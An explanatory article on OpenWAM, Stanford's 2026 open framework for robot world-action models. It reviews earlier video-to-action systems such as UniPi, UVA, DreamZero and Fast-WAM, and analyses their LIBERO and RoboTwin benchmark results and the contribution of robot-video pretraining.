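# OpenWAM: Stanford's open framework for world-action models

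## What a world-action model is

OpenWAM is an open framework from Stanford University for building world-action models, which are robot models that predict what the cameras will show next and produce the robot's commands together with that prediction. Ten people made it, including joint first authors Heng Yu, David Yuan and Juze Zhang, as well as Li Fei-Fei, Jiajun Wu and Ehsan Adeli. They put the project page and code online on 4 June 2026 and the paper on 6 October. A later workshop version, which revised some of the results, won a best position paper award at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning. The project page, *OpenWAM* (2026), links to code for training, testing and connecting separately trained parts, and to the weights of a video model. That model only predicts video, so anyone who wants to run a robot has to train the action side first, according to the OpenWAM model card. Yu,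 Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *OPENWAM* that they undertook the project because earlier systems differed in their video model, training data and way of joining video to action all at once, which made it hard to tell which choice mattered.

### One pan, three models

In one task Yu and colleagues use to test OpenWAM, a robot arm in front of a stove and a frying pan gets the instruction "turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it".

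A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the camera images and the instruction and outputs arm commands. It models p(a | o, l), the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction l. Its output doesn't describe where the pan will end up. Engineers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures paired with text, so it starts out able to tell a frying pan from a kettle. That training teaches it much less about how actions affect objects. In an example from NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, training on captions does not teach a network what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it.

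A pure world model, by contrast, represents p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation given the current one and an action. Given a picture of the stove and a candidate motion, such as gripping the handle and lifting, it outputs pictures of the pan rising, or of the pan tipping if the grip is bad. It does not choose the motion, so a planner or a person has to.

A world-action model (WAM) models p(o′, a | o, l). Given the picture (o) and the instruction (l), it generates a short video of the pan moving to the burner (o′) and the commands that go with it (a). It usually starts from a video backbone, a network that has already learned to generate video. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA learns only from errors in its actions, while a WAM also learns from errors in its predicted images.

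Researchers define the category slightly differently. *World Action Models*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, requires the predicted future to help produce the action, score it, or train the part of the model that produces it. This excludes a VLA that only adds a prediction loss and a simulator used only for practice. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* focuses more on the starting point and counts policies that start from a pretrained video or world model (a policy is whatever turns observations into actions). OpenWAM meets both definitions, though one of its settings is a borderline case under the survey's definition because it generates video and actions with no exchange between the two.

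### Inputs, outputs and demonstrations

An observation is the set of images the cameras capture at one moment. In OpenWAM's simulated tests, it consists of two 128-by-128-pixel images, one from a camera facing the scene and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. Proprioception is the robot's reading of its own body, here eight numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and two for its fingers. An action is seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

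A demonstration records the observation and action at every step while a person controls the robot to do a task. Imitation learning trains a model to output what the demonstrator did in the same situation. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the robot learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. This is slow when the only reward comes at the end, once the pan is on the stove. Imitation learning avoids this problem, but a demonstration contains only the one action the person chose from each position, and little information about what other movements would have caused.

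Large video models are slow. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that DreamZero, an NVIDIA WAM, makes about seven predictions a second, compared with around fifty for a traditional robot controller. One way around this is to predict an action chunk, a short run of consecutive commands. OpenWAM predicts 16 commands at a time in simulation, which is 0.8 seconds of movement at 20 commands a second. The robot executes the whole chunk, takes new images and predicts again, a cycle called closed-loop control. If the pan has slipped a centimetre, the next chunk starts from its new position. The commands within a chunk are fixed, though, so a slip in the first tenth of a second goes uncorrected until the chunk ends.

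### Latents, attention and denoising

Raw video contains far more numbers than a robot needs. A separate network called a variational autoencoder compresses it into latents, a much shorter list of numbers from which the same network can rebuild the pictures. In OpenWAM, four time steps from one camera hold 196,608 colour values. The autoencoder turns them into an 8 by 8 grid with 48 numbers in each cell, or 3,072 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. The video predictor works on these latents and can pass them to an action model without turning them back into pictures.

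The predictor is a transformer, a type of network that splits its input into pieces called tokens. Its central operation, attention, updates each token by mixing in information from other tokens, with weights computed for each input. A designer can block attention between particular tokens. For example, if the path from future video tokens to action tokens is blocked, the predicted video cannot influence the commands. Much of OpenWAM's comparison consists of opening and closing such paths while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

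The network generates new video by denoising. During training, the researchers mix random noise into the latents of a real clip and have the network estimate how to change the noisy latents back towards the clean ones. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and remove it gradually, which OpenWAM does in 20 steps. The current images and the instruction guide every step, so the resulting video shows this pan on this stove.

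Starting from noise helps when there are two good ways to pick up the pan, because different starting noise can lead to either. A network trained to give a single best guess tends to average the two, and a grasp halfway between them may miss the pan. The same method works for commands, where the noise is only 112 numbers, seven for each of the 16 steps.

### Two ways to split one prediction

Write O for the future video, A for the future actions, and C for the context, meaning everything available beforehand: past and present images, past actions, proprioception and the instruction. A WAM has to model p(O, A | C), the probability of a video and an action sequence together. The chain rule of probability allows two ways of splitting it:

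p(O, A | C) = p(O | C) × p(A | O, C)

p(O, A | C) = p(A | C) × p(O | A, C)

The first line describes predicting the video first and then the actions. The factor p(O | C) is a video predictor, which generates how the scene should look over the next moment if the task is going well. The factor p(A | O, C) is an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers the actions that lead from the current view to that future. The second line reverses the order. There p(A | C) predicts the actions, as a VLA does, and p(O | A, C) is a forward dynamics model (FDM), which predicts the video those actions will produce.

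*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the instruction out of both dynamics models. This is physically reasonable, because once the arm's movement is fixed, the instruction doesn't affect where the pan goes. But the chain rule keeps the whole context, and dropping part of it is harmless only if the rest contains everything relevant to the motion.

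An invented example shows that the two lines agree. Suppose that in 100 demonstrations people grip the pan from above 60 times and from the side 40 times, and that the pan lands on the burner in 54 of the first group and 30 of the second. We can calculate the probability that a person grips the pan from above and it lands on the burner in either order. Starting with the action gives 0.60 × 54/60 = 0.54. Starting with the outcome, the pan lands 84 times in 100, and 54 of those 84 began with a grip from above, which gives 0.84 × 54/84 = 0.54. Simply multiplying 0.84 by 0.60 gives about 0.50, which is wrong because it ignores the link between grip and outcome.

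One order may work better than the other because the equality holds for exact probabilities, while a network learns approximations. For each chunk, OpenWAM's video stage has to produce 24,576 latent numbers and its action stage only 112, but the video stage starts with what its backbone learned from earlier video. NVIDIA hypothesizes that inferring an action from a known outcome is usually easier than guessing it from an instruction, but acknowledges that clean matched comparisons don't yet support this. If the hypothesis is right, predicting video first is probably the better choice, because it gives the hard part of the problem to the network with the most relevant training.

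Generating video first risks passing errors in the video on to the actions. Yu and colleagues train the action stage of this version on recorded video, but in use it receives generated video. If the generated video shows the pan floating slightly off the gripper, the action stage has to find commands for a future that cannot happen. Generating actions first avoids this problem because the commands depend only on the context. But the predicted video then comes too late to improve them, unless the system generates several candidate actions and uses their predicted outcomes to choose one. Shen and colleagues also count this arrangement as a WAM.

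Whether the pieces share a network also matters. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, contrasts cascaded designs, in which a video generator passes finished frames to a separate action module, with joint designs, in which errors in the predicted video also adjust the weights used to produce actions. Two systems can therefore follow the same equation and learn different things. Yu and colleagues point out that when the pieces are trained separately, they need not be factors of any single joint distribution. The video predictor may generate futures unlike any the IDM was trained on.

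Finding out which order works best takes experiments that change the order and hold everything else fixed, because the algebra can't settle it. *World Action Models* by Wang, Shi and colleagues, a survey led from Fudan University (not the Singapore survey with the same main title), listed such matched comparisons among the things the field still lacked.

### LIBERO, the main test

Most of OpenWAM's results come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to another. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations, which human experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The tasks fall into suites:

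| Suite | Tasks | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Put a bowl on a plate; two identical bowls differ only in where they stand |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Pick up and place a different object in each task |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | Same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time |
| LIBERO-Long | 10 | Long tasks with varied objects and skills |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | Shorter tasks with varied objects and skills |

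The last two together make up LIBERO-100. Liu and colleagues intended LIBERO-90 for pretraining and LIBERO-Long for evaluation afterwards. OpenWAM's transfer experiments reverse this order, starting with models trained on LIBERO-Long and taking four new tasks from LIBERO-90, including the pan and stove task.

The simulator scores each task automatically by checking a list of goal conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the top drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it at the same moment. There is no partial credit, so a robot that opens the drawer but drops the bowl on the table scores the same as one that never moves. Other groups still use these official checks. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), for example, uses them on the same four ten-task suites.

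In an OpenWAM trial, the simulator sets out the objects and lets them settle for five steps, and the model then runs chunk after chunk. The trial stops and counts as a success as soon as the conditions hold. Otherwise it ends after at most 800 steps, about 40 seconds of robot time. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps in the original protocol.

A success percentage is the share of trials that end this way. Yu and colleagues test three separately trained copies of the model on each suite, running 50 trials on each of ten tasks, or 500 trials per copy. A score of 98% means about 490 successes in 500, and each trial changes a single copy's score by 0.2 points. The plus-or-minus figures beside the averages show how much the three copies' scores vary. All four ways of combining video and action are tested on the same starting layouts. The transfer tasks have only 50 trials each, so each trial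 changes the score by two points, and a model with a true success rate of 90% would often score four points higher or lower by chance.

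## Robots that act from predicted video, 2023 to spring 2026

### A video as the plan

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, an early system that generates a video of a task and then infers the robot's commands from it. Robots differ in their joints and controls, but a video of a block going into a bowl looks much the same whichever arm moves it. The team therefore hoped to train one video planner on recordings from many sources, including the internet, so that only a small action model would have to learn each robot's controls.

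UniPi first generates a few widely spaced frames from the current image and the instruction. A second pass fills in the frames between them, and an inverse dynamics model turns the completed video into commands. The planner receives the current image alongside every frame it denoises, because ordinary text-to-video models let the scene change during the clip. When the planner never received the current image, a simulated arm succeeded in 13.2% of block-placing tasks. Supplying the image as the first frame raised that to 52.4%, and the full system reached 59.1%.

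In these tasks, the arm had to drop a white block into a bowl to colour it, then put it where the instruction said, for example to the right of a cyan block. The planner trained on 200,000 scripted examples covering 70% of the instructions. On the remaining instructions, UniPi succeeded in 60.1% of simple placements and 46.1% of placements relative to another block. The best scores among four methods that predicted actions directly were 13.2% and 9.6%, but these were weak baselines, scoring below 20% even on instructions they had trained on. For real scenes, the team tested only the predicted videos, using a classifier to judge from the last frame whether the task looked complete. Pretraining on internet data raised the share judged complete from 72.6% to 77.1%.

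UniPi's inverse model trains separately from its planner, so, as Du and colleagues point out, it can learn from a different, smaller and possibly suboptimal dataset. For example, a recording of an arm missing a block is a poor demonstration of the task, but the model can still learn from it which movement produced which pictures. Yu and colleagues identify this feature as particularly close to their own work on reusing action models.

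The main weakness was speed. A highly photorealistic video could take a minute to generate, so in all its experiments the team generated one video, extracted all the commands from it and executed them without making new observations.

### Several predictions from one model

Two systems from spring 2025 put video and actions into a single network. *Unified Video Action Model* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced UVA, in which a transformer turns past images and actions into one shared set of latents. Two small denoising networks use these latents, one to produce future video and the other to produce actions. All three networks train together. When controlling the robot, UVA skips the video network.

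UVA took 0.23 seconds to produce 16 commands in simulation, compared with 24 seconds for UniPi. It scored 90% on LIBERO-Long, where UniPi scored zero. The comparison may be unfair to UniPi. Its official code wasn't available, so Li, Gao and colleagues used another implementation, which generated raw pixels.

A version of UVA trained without video prediction scored 86% on LIBERO-Long, four points lower than the full model. On a task that requires pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, removing video prediction lowered the score from 98% to 45%. Predicting video during training can evidently help a robot even if it never generates video when it acts.

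During training, UVA sometimes has to fill in missing actions or images, so the same model can serve as an inverse or forward dynamics model. The team tested the forward model with a separate policy that had learned to push either of two blocks to either of two squares. At each step, the policy proposed 100 action sequences, UVA predicted their outcomes, and the robot began the sequence predicted to bring the right block closest to the right square. Success over 40 trials rose from 38% to 60%, compared with 75% when the simulator itself predicted the outcomes. The policy had no information about which block should go where, so much of the gain came from giving it a goal, but UVA's predictions were accurate enough to steer it toward that goal.

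The other system, UWM, comes from Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified World Models*. It gets its different modes by setting the noise separately for future images and for actions. Pure noise contains no information, so holding the future images at pure noise is equivalent to leaving them unknown. Supplying them without noise tells the model what the future should be. The same applies to actions, which gives four modes:

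| Future images | Actions | What the model acts as |
|---|---|---|
| Held at pure noise | Generated | Policy |
| Generated | Held at pure noise | Video predictor |
| Supplied without noise | Generated | Inverse dynamics model |
| Generated | Supplied without noise | Forward dynamics model |

The researchers draw the two noise levels independently at random, so the network trains on every combination. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the network's noise predictions for the actions and the images. The network can also train on videos with no recorded actions, with pure noise in place of the actions.

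Zhu and colleagues pretrained UWM on 2,000 real-robot recordings from the DROID dataset, then fine-tuned it on five tasks with a real arm. Under familiar conditions, UWM succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 52% for Diffusion Policy, which denoises actions without predicting images. Adding another 2,000 DROID recordings with the actions removed raised UWM's average to 83%. These extra videos showed the same kind of robot, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary internet video would help. On five simulated LIBERO-Long tasks with altered starting conditions, UWM scored 79% and Diffusion Policy 71%.

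A smaller experiment compared the inverse model with the policy. The team gave UWM the real future images from a demonstration and had it produce the actions. Within the length of the original demonstration, the inverse model completed two tasks 65% and 55% of the time, compared with 47% and 26% for the policy. With 1,000 steps, the policy's success rates rose to 100% and 97%. It strayed from the demonstrated path but usually recovered. An inverse model can therefore follow a good plan closely, but this test used recorded futures and did not measure how well the model performs with a flawed generated one.

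UVA and UWM offer similar modes, but according to the survey *From Video to Control* (2026), UVA needs less compute when the robot needs only actions. UVA runs only its small action network at each denoising step, while UWM runs the whole transformer.

### Larger video models

In early 2026, several groups built robot models on video generators with billions of parameters. These generators are usually bidirectional, meaning each frame can attend to both earlier and later frames. That works for producing a finished clip, but a robot receives new images as it acts and needs to predict from what has already happened. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), which describes the successor to LingBot-VA, notes that earlier systems adapted bidirectional generators by training them further. LingBot-VA and DreamZero both ended up chunk-causal, meaning they generate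 video in short blocks that can use earlier blocks but not later ones.

**LingBot-VA**, described in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a narrower network for actions to Wan2.2-5B, an open video generator with five billion parameters. The two networks have separate weights but exchange information through shared attention, a design called a Mixture-of-Transformers. For each block, LingBot-VA partly denoises the future video, then generates the commands that should bring it about. It can stop denoising early because its training includes noisy video, from which it learns to extract the motion without a clean picture.

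Its inverse model also receives earlier images and actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the present and future views alone are not enough because they may not show, for example, whether the robot has already grasped an object. UniPi's inverse model worked with frames alone, and OpenWAM's transfer experiments address this disagreement.

To save time, LingBot-VA computes the next commands while the robot is still executing the previous ones. In a simple version, the video generator tended to continue its own earlier prediction instead of using the latest camera image. That version had a 74.3% success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. The team then added a forward dynamics step, which starts from the latest real image and predicts the result of the commands being executed. This raised the success rate to 90.4%, compared with 92.9% for the version that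 waits for each movement to finish.

Li, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on about 16,000 hours of robot data. It averaged 98.5% across four LIBERO suites and scored 98.5% on LIBERO-Long. When they skipped this pretraining and started from the original Wan2.2, the model's RoboTwin score fell from 92.9% to 80.6%. The pretraining included both video and actions, so this comparison doesn't show how much the video contributed.

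**DreamZero**, introduced in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), generates video and actions together. It adapts Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video model, so that a single network denoises both. The researchers recorded about 500 hours of data with a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, and favoured variety over repeated demonstrations of the same task. After each movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which stops errors from building up.

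The team tested DreamZero in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On ten kinds of task from its training data, it averaged 62.2%, while the better of two leading VLAs scored 27.4%. On ten tasks absent from the training data, including ironing and untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. Both VLAs had trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero, after training on thousands of hours from other robots.

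A basic version of DreamZero was too slow, taking 5.7 seconds per action chunk. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds on two NVIDIA GB200 chips, partly by training the model to produce clean actions while the video was still very noisy. The model trained this way scored 74% on clearing a table with one denoising step. The ordinary model scored 52% with one step and 83% with four.

**GigaWorld-Policy**, from March 2026, is designed around actions and uses future video only as a training signal. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026), published in July, describes a faster version that also learns from future video but generates only actions when it runs. Generating them takes 85 milliseconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card. UVA had used the same principle a year earlier, without building on a large video generator.

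### Fast-WAM: is the generated video necessary?

Most of these systems predict video during training and generate it while the robot is working, so either stage could explain a system's good performance. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Fast-WAM*.

Fast-WAM has four versions, each built from Wan2.2-5B with an added one-billion-parameter action network. The standard version learns to predict future video and actions, but blocks attention between the two. At test time, it generates no future video. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network uses the result to generate 32 commands. Fast-WAM-Joint generates video and actions together, much as DreamZero does. Fast-WAM-IDM generates the video first, as LingBot-VA does. The fourth version is standard Fast-WAM trained without the video loss.

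None of the four was pretrained on robot data. For LIBERO, the team trained them on the demonstrations from the four ten-task suites and ran 2,000 trials across the 40 tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the RoboTwin average in the last column.

| Version | Video at test time | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO average | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 91.8 |
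| Fast-WAM-Joint | With actions | 99.6 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 90.6 |
| Fast-WAM-IDM | Before actions | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| No video training | None | 89.2 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 93.5 | 83.8 |

Removing video training lowered scores by 4.1 points on LIBERO and 8 on RoboTwin. Removing video generation at test time lowered the average LIBERO score by less than a point, and on RoboTwin the version without it scored slightly higher than the other two. Even the fourth version started from Wan2.2, which had already been trained on video, so its scores show the value of continuing to predict video while learning to control the robot, not what would happen without any video training.

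The team also trained the models to fold towels with a real robot, using 60 hours of demonstrations. The version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The three versions with video training did far better and performed similarly. Of these, Fast-WAM-IDM succeeded most often, while standard Fast-WAM finished sooner. A pretrained VLA called π0.5 succeeded more often and finished sooner than all of them.

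Standard Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a chunk on one graphics card, and Fast-WAM-IDM took 810. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be valuable mainly for the representations a model learns during training, rather than for the future it generates at test time.

I think their evidence is strong for the first half of that conclusion but shakier for the second. In 500 trials each on LIBERO-Long, standard Fast-WAM, which didn't generate video, failed 24 times, while the two versions that did, Fast-WAM-Joint and Fast-WAM-IDM, failed 16 and 12 times. A gap of 12 failures is about the most that chance would easily produce, but it appears on the suite with the longest tasks, where looking ahead should help most.

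The averages on RoboTwin are close, but the two versions differ widely on some tasks. On pressing a stapler, standard Fast-WAM succeeded in 90% of trials in clean scenes and Fast-WAM-IDM in only 50%. On moving a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM-IDM led by 89% to 77%. Across the 50 tasks, the gains and losses from generating the video roughly cancelled out.

The best reason to generate video of the future anyway is that robots will face tasks for which they have no demonstrations. Fast-WAM's benchmarks supplied demonstrations of every task, so a model could learn to go straight from the image to the right movement. For an unfamiliar task, a video generator may still be able to show roughly what success looks like, and an action model can follow its video. DreamZero's results fit this account. Ye and colleagues found that most of its failures began with a mistake in the video, which the robot then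 carried out. In a separate test of simple pick-and-place tasks, replacing the 14-billion-parameter video model with a 5-billion-parameter one reduced the score from 50% to 21%.

Ye and colleagues also trained DreamZero on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks, with no recorded robot actions. Its average score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true gain could be much smaller. These results don't prove that DreamZero needs to generate video at test time, because the researchers didn't compare it with an identically trained version that didn't generate video. It's still plausible that DreamZero needs to do so, and Fast-WAM's experiments don't rule it out.

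Generated video also lets separately trained models work together. UniPi could train its planner and inverse model on different data because the planner passed ordinary video frames to the inverse model. Standard Fast-WAM doesn't generate future video that another action model could use, so teaching a robot a new task by replacing only its video predictor requires a system that does.

### Why the scores were hard to compare

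By spring 2026 there were working examples of several designs, but they differed in too many ways at once:

| System | Video model | Main robot training data | Order in the design | Generated while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPi | Own diffusion model | 200,000 simulated videos per benchmark | Video, then actions | Full video, then all commands |
| UVA | Own 0.5-billion-parameter model | Demonstrations of the test tasks | Shared latents, separate outputs | Actions only |
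| UWM | Own diffusion transformer | 2,000 DROID recordings, plus 2,000 without actions | Together, with separate noise levels | Actions only, as a policy |
| LingBot-VA | Wan2.2, 5 billion | About 16,000 hours | Video, then actions | Partly denoised video, then actions |
| DreamZero | Wan2.1, 14 billion | About 500 hours | Together | Video and actions |
| Fast-WAM | Wan2.2, 5 billion | Demonstrations of the test tasks | Separate predictions | Actions only |

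On LIBERO-Long, LingBot-VA scored 98.5% and standard Fast-WAM 95.2%. LingBot-VA generates future video, but it also had 16,000 hours of pretraining that Fast-WAM lacked, so either difference could explain the gap. DreamZero is even harder to compare because its main results come from real robots and are scored with partial credit.

Comparing published scores is a poor way to choose between generating video before actions and skipping it, because even similar systems can score very differently. Without robot pretraining, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM-IDM both start from Wan2.2-5B and generate video before actions, but on the standard version of RoboTwin, LingBot-VA scored 80.6% and Fast-WAM-IDM 91.2%. Fast-WAM-IDM has an action network nearly three times as large, trained with a learning rate ten times as high, and the two teams trained for different numbers of steps. That gap is far larger than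 the difference of about one point in average score between Fast-WAM's versions that generate video and those that skip it.

Fast-WAM's four versions were a big improvement on this because they shared a video model and most of their training. But Fast-WAM didn't include a version that generates actions before video, or test whether separately trained parts could work together. Wang et al.'s OpenWAM, a separate project with a paper dated September 2026, addressed the comparison problem with interchangeable modules. Yu and colleagues instead gave every version of their OpenWAM the same pretrained video model, and varied the order of generation and the attention between future video and actions.

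## The shared video model, June to October 2026

All four versions of OpenWAM start from Wan2.2-5B, Alibaba's open video generator, which LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM also use. *RoboHarness* (2026) describes Wan2.2-5B's training data as web video. A model like this can continue a picture of a hand reaching for a cup, but a robot needs it to continue pictures from a wrist camera, in short blocks, while the robot is moving. Before adding actions, Yu and colleagues trained Wan2.2 further on robot video and changed which other frames each frame can use information from.

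### From whole clips to chunks

Wan2.2 denoises a whole clip at once, using bidirectional attention. If the clip shows an arm reaching for a frying pan, gripping it and lifting it, the frames of the reach take in information from the frames of the lift while both are still partly noise. This helps keep the clip consistent, because the generator can adjust the grip to suit the lift. A robot can't use later frames this way, because during the reach the lift hasn't happened yet.

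Wan2.2's autoencoder already respects time order. It encodes the first frame alone and then compresses each later group of four frames into one latent frame, according to *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Tokyo team separate from OpenWAM's. The transformer needs changing, however, because its attention runs both ways across the latent frames.

Yu and colleagues kept the autoencoder and restricted the attention. In their LIBERO models, a chunk is four latent frames, or 16 steps of robot movement. A future chunk may attend to the current image, earlier images and the chunks generated before it, but not to later chunks. Inside a chunk, attention still runs both ways, and the model denoises all four latent frames together. For a video of n chunks, this means

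p(O₁, …, Oₙ | C) = p(O₁ | C) × p(O₂ | O₁, C) × … × p(Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁, C)

where O₁ is the first chunk of future video and C, at this stage, contains only the images so far and a text description. The model produces each factor with one round of denoising.

The restriction also saves computation. The results for a chunk don't depend on later chunks, so the network can store them and reuse them for the next chunk. With bidirectional attention, every new frame would change the results for all the earlier ones. OpenWAM's history covers up to 15 chunks, or 12 seconds of simulated movement, which comes to 1,920 video tokens at 32 tokens per latent frame.

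This stage needs no record of the robot's commands, because the recorded video provides the training target for each noisy clip. The researchers gave the model no actions or proprioception, which let them combine recordings that would otherwise be hard to combine. One robot may log joint angles and another the position of its gripper, while a video of a person in a kitchen has no such data. The drawback is that the model learns what usually happens next but not which command causes it, so it must learn that later from demonstrations.

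A test on a real robot suggests that video without actions can help a lot. In *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026), pretraining on DROID videos without their actions raised average success from 10.0% to 57.5% with the same 50 demonstrations per task. The largest gains came on pushing a tomato and cooking soup. Inserting a peg remained difficult, perhaps because it takes more precision than the model could learn from pictures.

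### What the robot video contains

The corpus holds about 3.34 million recordings and 14,640 hours of video, close to the 16,000 hours behind LingBot-VA, which came with actions. Yu and colleagues list eight sources:

| Source | Content | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternData-A1 | Synthetic robot manipulation | 637,498 | 7,434 |
| AgiBot World Beta | Real robots | 1,003,672 | 2,976 |
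| Open X-Embodiment | Many kinds of robot, from 49 datasets | 1,300,749 | 1,911 |
| RoboCOIN | Real two-armed robots | 183,157 | 1,307 |
| FastUMI-100K | Manipulation guided by people | 92,823 | 462 |
| RoboMIND | Several kinds of robot | 107,877 | 306 |
| Ego-Exo4D | People handling objects | 5,035 | 221 |
| UMI and related sets | Manipulation guided by people | 5,430 | 25 |

InternData-A1, which is synthetic, makes up 51% of the hours but only 19% of the recordings, because its recordings last 42 seconds on average, compared with about five seconds in Open X-Embodiment. The share of synthetic video in training therefore depends on how the team sampled clips. It would be about half if they sampled evenly by time, or a fifth if they sampled evenly by recording. Yu and colleagues report the hours before sampling but not the resulting mix. Rendered video may be especially useful for LIBERO,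 which is itself a simulator, but no experiment tests this by leaving it out.

Very little of the corpus shows ordinary human activity. Ego-Exo4D supplies 1.5% of the hours, and recordings that people guided, mostly with handheld grippers, supply another 3.3%. OpenWAM's results are therefore poor evidence on whether a robot can learn from videos of people cooking or tidying up.

Training took 14 days on 32 NVIDIA B200 chips, or about 10,750 chip-hours. The team did this training once and started all its main robot models from the result.

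### Three starting points

To measure what this stage contributed, Yu and colleagues trained two versions of OpenWAM on LIBERO-Long from three sets of starting weights. Video-then-action (VTA) generates the video before the actions, while Joint generates them together. Within each version, the architecture and task training were the same for all three sets of weights. The table gives success rates in per cent.

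| Starting weights of the video model | VTA | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 27.2 |
| Original Wan2.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 |
| After robot-video pretraining | 97.8 | 96.6 |

VTA failed in about 32 out of 100 trials with the original Wan2.2, and in about two after robot-video pretraining. General video also helped a great deal, since starting from the original Wan2.2 instead of random weights added 48 points for VTA and 35 for Joint. Robot-video pretraining then added another 29 points for VTA and 34 for Joint.

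The better weights may have improved the robot's actions directly, as well as its predicted video. OpenWAM's action network starts as a narrowed copy of the video network, so changing the video weights probably changed the starting weights of both networks.

The ranking of the two versions also depends on the starting weights. Joint led by seven points when training started from random weights, while VTA led by six when it started from the original Wan2.2. The gap shrank to about one point after robot-video pretraining.

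The large gain has at least two possible causes, because the new data and chunk-causal attention were introduced together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this on their project page. All the models in the table use the same chunk-causal design during task training. The robot-trained model had already trained with it for two weeks on 32 chips, whereas the original Wan2.2 had to learn it during a short period of task training, while also learning robot scenes and how to produce commands.

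Two more runs would separate the causes. In one, the team would introduce chunk-causal attention using general web video without robots. In the other, it would train Wan2.2 on the robot corpus with its original attention and switch to chunk-causal attention only for the LIBERO tasks. Without these runs, the 29 points can be attributed only to the combined changes.

### Fast-WAM's high score without robot video

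Fast-WAM makes the result harder to interpret. Without robot pretraining, its standard version scored 95.2% on LIBERO-Long, and the versions closest to VTA and Joint scored 97.6% and 96.8%. The last two scores are almost identical to those VTA and Joint reached after pretraining on 14,640 hours of robot video.

Fast-WAM's score appears reproducible. According to Hugging Face's *FastWAM* documentation, a released copy of the standard version succeeded in 94.0% of 500 LIBERO-Long trials, with only six more failures than the original score implies.

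The two projects used the same starting weights, so the difference must come from what they did with them:

| | OpenWAM, from original Wan2.2 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Images from each camera | 128 × 128 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Earlier chunks available | Up to 15 | None |
| Video predicted per chunk | Four latent frames over 0.8 seconds | Two latent frames over 1.6 seconds |
| Action network | 2 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
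| Task demonstrations | One suite at a time | Four suites together |
| Task training | 10,000 updates of 10 examples | 20,000 updates of 128 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, constant after a brief warm-up | 0.0001, gradually reduced |
| Video first, LIBERO-Long | 68.4% | 97.6% |
| Both together, LIBERO-Long | 62.2% | 96.8% |

OpenWAM had far less task training than Fast-WAM, processing 100,000 examples compared with 2.56 million. *RoboHarness* gives the size of Fast-WAM's released LIBERO dataset as 277,713 frames, or 3.86 hours, so Fast-WAM processed about nine examples for every frame. OpenWAM processed fewer examples than the 138,090 steps in the LIBERO-Long demonstrations. The examples aren't quite equivalent, because OpenWAM's can include a long history, but that is unlikely to make up the difference. Heavy task training is also normal for this family of models. *Faster-WAM* (2026),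 a later system built on Wan2.2-5B, used 21,700 updates of 128 examples, or about 2.78 million examples in total.

Randomly initialized video models are a useful check because they have no pretraining to lose or preserve. Yu, Li and colleagues trained two with Fast-WAM's architecture, but had them predict features of future images instead of generating video. The two models averaged 71.2% and 84.4% across the four LIBERO suites. The better one must have scored at least 37% on LIBERO-Long, even if it scored perfectly on the other three suites. OpenWAM's randomly initialized versions scored 20.0% and 27.2% on LIBERO-Long. The methods differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that OpenWAM's task training works less well than theirs from any weak starting point, including the original Wan2.2.

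Image size may have contributed, since Fast-WAM's images have three times as many pixels, which should make it easier to see whether the gripper is lined up with a handle. OpenWAM scored 97.8% with small images after robot pretraining, so they don't prevent good control. But the original Wan2.2 probably learned from much larger images and may have needed longer to adapt to small ones.

Chunk-causal attention is a less convincing explanation on its own. Yuan and colleagues made a small version of the same change to Wan2.2 without special pretraining, by blocking the current frame from attending to future frames in standard Fast-WAM. But Fast-WAM predicts one chunk from one current observation, while OpenWAM also has to handle a long history of earlier chunks.

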